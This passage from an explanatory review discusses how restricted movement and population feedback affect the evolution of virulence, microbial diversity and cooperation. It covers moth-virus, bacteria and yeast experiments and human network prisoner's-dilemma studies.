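The pattern of migration can therefore determine whether restraint evolves. The disadvantage of rapacity may not have been entirely emergent, however. Prudent phages might be more productive because they leave more bacteria alive to multiply, or because each infected cell releases more new phages. The second would be a direct trade-off, which the basic host–consumer model does not include.

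Mike Boots and Michael Mealor reported a similar result for an insect virus in *Science* in 2007. Mealor's doctoral thesis, *Spatial Heterogeneity in Ecology* (2004), describes an experiment with the same design and the same insect, the Indian meal moth. The moth's caterpillars live in their food and catch a lethal virus mainly by eating infected caterpillars. Mealor made the food soft, intermediate or hard, which changed how far the caterpillars could move. After 40 weeks, he extracted virus from four populations on each food and fed it to healthy caterpillars.

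| Food | Average distance moved by young caterpillars | Caterpillars killed by the extracted virus: average (range) | Deaths per virus particle (hard food = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 10.7 cm | 51% (31–69%) | 2.8 |
| Intermediate | 5.1 cm | 47% (19–86%) | 3.1 |
| Hard | 2.8 cm | 26% (3–44%) | 1 |

The last column uses particle counts from the most concentrated samples. By this measure, virus from hard food was about half as infective as Mealor's starting stock, which suggests that restricted movement lowered infectivity.

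The size of the difference is uncertain. When Mealor diluted the samples a further thousandfold, the counts fell only two- to fourfold, so the counts probably included much besides virus. His statistical test also treated four counts from each population's virus as independent data, although each food had only four populations. The direction of the effect is better supported, because virus from hard food had higher counts in its most concentrated samples but killed about half as many caterpillars as virus from soft food.

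Mealor attributes the result to local depletion, in which a highly infective strain soon runs out of healthy caterpillars nearby. Visible infection was always fatal, so a less infective strain could not have gained by letting its hosts survive. That makes the usual trade-off between transmission and host survival a less likely explanation. But the hosts may have evolved too, which they do not do in the host–consumer model. In a later experiment, the same species became less cannibalistic when it evolved with limited movement, and this virus spreads through cannibalism.

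*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review, reports a theoretical consensus that restricted movement favours less harmful parasites. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* reports an exception in a phage that infects the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some variants of the phage kill faster when several phages infect the same cell, but are worse at reaching new hosts. The experiment ran for about 20 phage generations in 24 populations of 12 wells each. Every well started with a million phages per bacterium, so phages competed inside the same cells, which can favour fast killers. The host–consumer model leaves out this competition because each site holds at most one consumer.

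Evidence from outside these experiments is less direct. Mealor cites comparisons in which water-borne bacteria, which can reach distant hosts, cause more deaths than bacteria that pass directly between hosts. But water can also carry bacteria away from a host too ill to move, which would favour deadly strains for a different reason. He also notes that parasites often become more harmful when researchers repeatedly transfer them to new hosts. Each transfer mixes the hosts, which may remove the disadvantage of exhausting nearby hosts.

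National Geographic's *Viruses evolve to be more infectious in well-connected populations* suggests that globalisation will produce more infectious viruses. The moth experiments make this plausible, but they did not test changes in population density, immunity or medical care, which human travel also brings.

### Rock–paper–scissors bacteria

Local interaction can also preserve diversity. In 2002 Kerr and colleagues grew three strains of *E. coli* that outcompete one another in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors. One strain makes a toxin that kills sensitive cells. Sensitive cells outgrow resistant cells because resistance slows growth. Resistant cells outgrow the toxin producers because resistance and toxin production both slow the producers' growth.

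All three strains persisted on undisturbed plates, but only the resistant strain lasted in flasks and on plates where the researchers mixed the cells at each transfer. In a mixed population, toxin producers can eliminate sensitive cells everywhere. No remaining competitor can then outgrow the resistant cells, and they displace the producers. On an undisturbed plate, each strain advances at the edges of some patches and retreats at others. Coexistence requires this spatial arrangement to last from one transfer to the next, since growth on a surface alone did not preserve all three strains on the mixed plates.

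*Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* uses this kind of cycle to study restraint. Resistant cells that grow faster displace more toxin producers, which lets sensitive cells spread and displace the resistant cells. When dispersal is limited, many of the displaced resistant cells are descendants of the fast growers, so slower growth can evolve.

### Yeast that share sugar

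Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, tested the assumption that population size stays constant. Their cooperators were yeast cells that make an enzyme to split sucrose into simpler sugars. Only about 1% of those sugars stay with the cell that produced them, and the rest drift away to other cells. Cheaters lack the gene for the enzyme, so they avoid the burden of making it. Sanchez and Gore diluted the cultures 667-fold into fresh liquid each day, and measured cell density and the share of cooperators.

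Sixty mixed cultures of cooperators and cheaters grew for five days, or about 50 generations. Density and cooperator share looked erratic when plotted over time, but plotting one against the other showed two clear outcomes. Cultures that started with enough cells and cooperators spiralled towards about 58,000 cells per microlitre, of which 9% were cooperators. The others died out, even though their share of cooperators was rising. Cheaters grow faster when shared sugar is plentiful, but when cooperators are scarce there is little to share, and the 1% of its own sugar that each cooperator keeps gives it an advantage.

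The ecological public goods game has a similar feedback, but group size changes instead of the amount of shared sugar. In both cases cooperators keep part of what they produce, so they don't need to cluster. The yeast grew in continuously shaken liquid, so spatial structure is an unlikely explanation.

Sanchez and Gore note that earlier studies missed the feedback because they reset the density at the start of each growth cycle. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes an earlier yeast experiment in which the two strains usually coexisted, consistent with a snowdrift game. That game may describe the competition well at a fixed starting density, but it cannot predict that a culture will die out.

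Population size was a poor guide to how well a culture could recover. Pure cooperators settled at about 60,000 cells per microlitre, only slightly more than the mixed cultures. But after a single 32,000-fold dilution, all six pure cultures recovered and all six mixed cultures died out. The pure cultures had about 12 times as many cooperators, so more were left after the dilution to rebuild the sugar supply.

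The speed of environmental change also affected survival. Only one of six mixed cultures survived when the daily dilution rose from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, but all six survived when the dilution first stayed at 1,333-fold for ten days. All the pure cultures survived both treatments.

In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (2017), Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues engineered bacteria to share a substance that protects them from a lethal stress, and studied them under spatial constraints as the population size changed. Cheaters caused the population to collapse, but the collapse could help cooperation persist, possibly because small groups vary more in their makeup by chance, so some of the groups left after a collapse are mostly cooperators.

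### People on fixed networks

Experiments with people usually test fixed-payoff games, because the researchers set the payoff for each choice. In the standard comparison, some players keep the same neighbours throughout, and others get new ones every round. Both groups have the same number of neighbours at a time, so the comparison tests the effect of keeping the same neighbours.

*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed an experiment with 400 players. Groups of 16 played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with opposite edges joined. Fifteen groups had fixed neighbours and ten had reshuffled ones. Cooperation declined in both kinds of group, with no significant difference between them, and median earnings were almost the same, at €15.4 and €15.0.

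A 4 × 4 lattice has little room for clusters, but a much larger experiment had a similar result. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) recruited 1,229 students from 42 schools and placed 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice and 604 on an irregular network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks. With reshuffled neighbours, cooperation was low from the start. But the same students played the reshuffled rounds second, so what they had learned in the first part could have affected that comparison.

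*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) compared five networks of 24 players, ranging from separate tight groups to a random regular graph. Network shape had no significant effect on average contributions.

Letting players move around a grid did not help cooperation either. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2015), Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez found that clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, because cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating defectors.

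### How people choose

In many lattice models, players switch strategy by copying a neighbour who earned more. The choices in the 400-player experiment are weak evidence that people follow this rule, even though they matched the previous action of the highest-earning neighbour about 75% of the time. That neighbour was nearly always a defector, so a player who defected for any reason appeared to be copying. When Grujić and colleagues randomly reassigned the neighbourhoods in their data, the match was only slightly weaker.

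Players also switched to actions that none of their neighbours had just used. Someone surrounded by cooperators would sometimes defect, which can break up a cluster from the inside. Under pure imitation, a cluster can lose members only at its edges.

A player's own previous action was a better guide to what they did next. When many neighbours had cooperated, people who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again, but people who had just defected were less likely to cooperate. The term for this pattern, "moody conditional cooperation", comes from an earlier lattice experiment by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*.

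Under this rule, a cluster of cooperators does not spread by earning more. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modeled a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and predicted that network structure would neither help nor harm cooperation. The experiment with 1,229 students matched that prediction, but cooperation also declined slowly, which the model did not predict.

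The two experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether payoffs influence players' choices. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that differences in payoff did not predict the students' next choices. In the 400-player experiment, people were more likely to switch when a neighbour using the other action had earned more. But simulations of an imitation rule fitted to those choices, including the spontaneous switches, produced the same level of cooperation whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled, even on much larger lattices. Payoff-based copying may therefore be too weak or too noisy to maintain clusters of cooperators.

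### When benefits are large relative to the number of neighbours

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued that most earlier experiments had used payoffs for which theory predicts no benefit from a fixed network. They tested the rule b/c > k on rings where each player had k neighbours and could pay a cost c per neighbour to give each of them a benefit b.

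In Rand and colleagues' first experiment, 109 students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high with fixed neighbours and declined with reshuffled ones. In the second experiment, 1,163 online players played 15 rounds, and the treatments covered every combination of two, four or six neighbours (k) with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. With fixed neighbours, cooperation stabilised in the second half when b/c was greater than k and kept declining otherwise. Cooperation declined even when b/c was greater than k if the neighbours were reshuffled.

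Clusters of cooperators formed only on the fixed networks that satisfied the rule b/c > k. On these networks, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% when b/c was at or below k. At that 5.1% rate, theory requires b/c to exceed 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four, and the successful treatments also met these stricter conditions.

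Some earlier experiments used payoffs that don't reduce to a single benefit and cost. For these games, Rand and colleagues replaced b/c with (P + S − R − T)/(R + S − P − T), which equals b/c in a donation game.

| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours, k | Did the rule predict cooperation? | Did the network raise cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 players, analysed by Grujić and colleagues (2012) | 3 | 4 | No | No |
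| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No | No |
| Grujić and colleagues (2010) | 5.67 | 8 | No | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, irregular network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes | No |
| Rand and colleagues, first experiment | 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The large student experiment is the main difficulty for this argument. Rand and colleagues point out that it ran each network only once and that school students may have experimented more with their choices. Another experiment met the condition with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours, but its players had to work out the payoffs as they played. These explanations are plausible, but Rand and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results. The review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) concludes that fixed networks can stabilise cooperation only when the condition holds. The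 student experiment suggests that meeting the condition may not be enough.

The rule could also succeed for reasons unrelated to copying. With four neighbours, b = 60 and c = 10, a cooperator pays 40 and gets 60 back from a single cooperating neighbour. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose money would therefore follow the same threshold, as Rand and colleagues acknowledge.

Reciprocity could also explain the result, since reshuffling both breaks up clusters and stops players from responding to the same people again. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in earlier experiments with fixed partners. But most of those experiments had lower benefits or more neighbours, which also make reciprocity harder. The threshold still had an effect after Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c alone, so large benefits by themselves do not explain it.

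People cooperate more reliably when they can choose their partners. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often, but not when changes were rare. Players dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. Moving on a grid gives players less control over their partners, because a player who leaves one defector may arrive beside another.

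### Effects that are hard to separate

Models can vary the range of infection separately from the range of reproduction. In models by Boots and Akira Sasaki, local infection limits infectivity to some extent even when hosts reproduce across the whole population, and local reproduction limits it further. The moth experiment cannot measure these two effects separately, because the caterpillars carry the virus and hard food therefore restricts both ranges. Hard food also changed the number of hosts. Mealor collected an average of 22 infected caterpillars from each hard-food population and 52 from each soft-food population, so density may have contributed to the difference in the virus.

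The undisturbed plates have a similar limitation. Bacteria on them compete with their neighbours and leave offspring nearby, and mixing disrupts both processes. The experiment shows that local processes can preserve diversity, but not whether local competition would be enough if offspring could settle anywhere.

Wells differ from continuous space because researchers choose the size and boundaries of every patch, whereas in the host–consumer model the consumers create the patches. Kerr and colleagues' phage results support the prediction that local migration favours restraint, but a model of fixed patches with local migration could make the same prediction.

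*Death and chemotaxis* (2026) follows *E. coli* and the phage T4 through a continuous transparent gel. The bacteria swim towards better conditions in a moving front, and a fast enough front can outrun the infection without new resistance mutations. More phages delay the front but do not change its eventual speed. At high phage concentrations, most of the bacteria die at first, then less susceptible ones re-establish the front. Hosts in the host–consumer model cannot escape this way because they never move.
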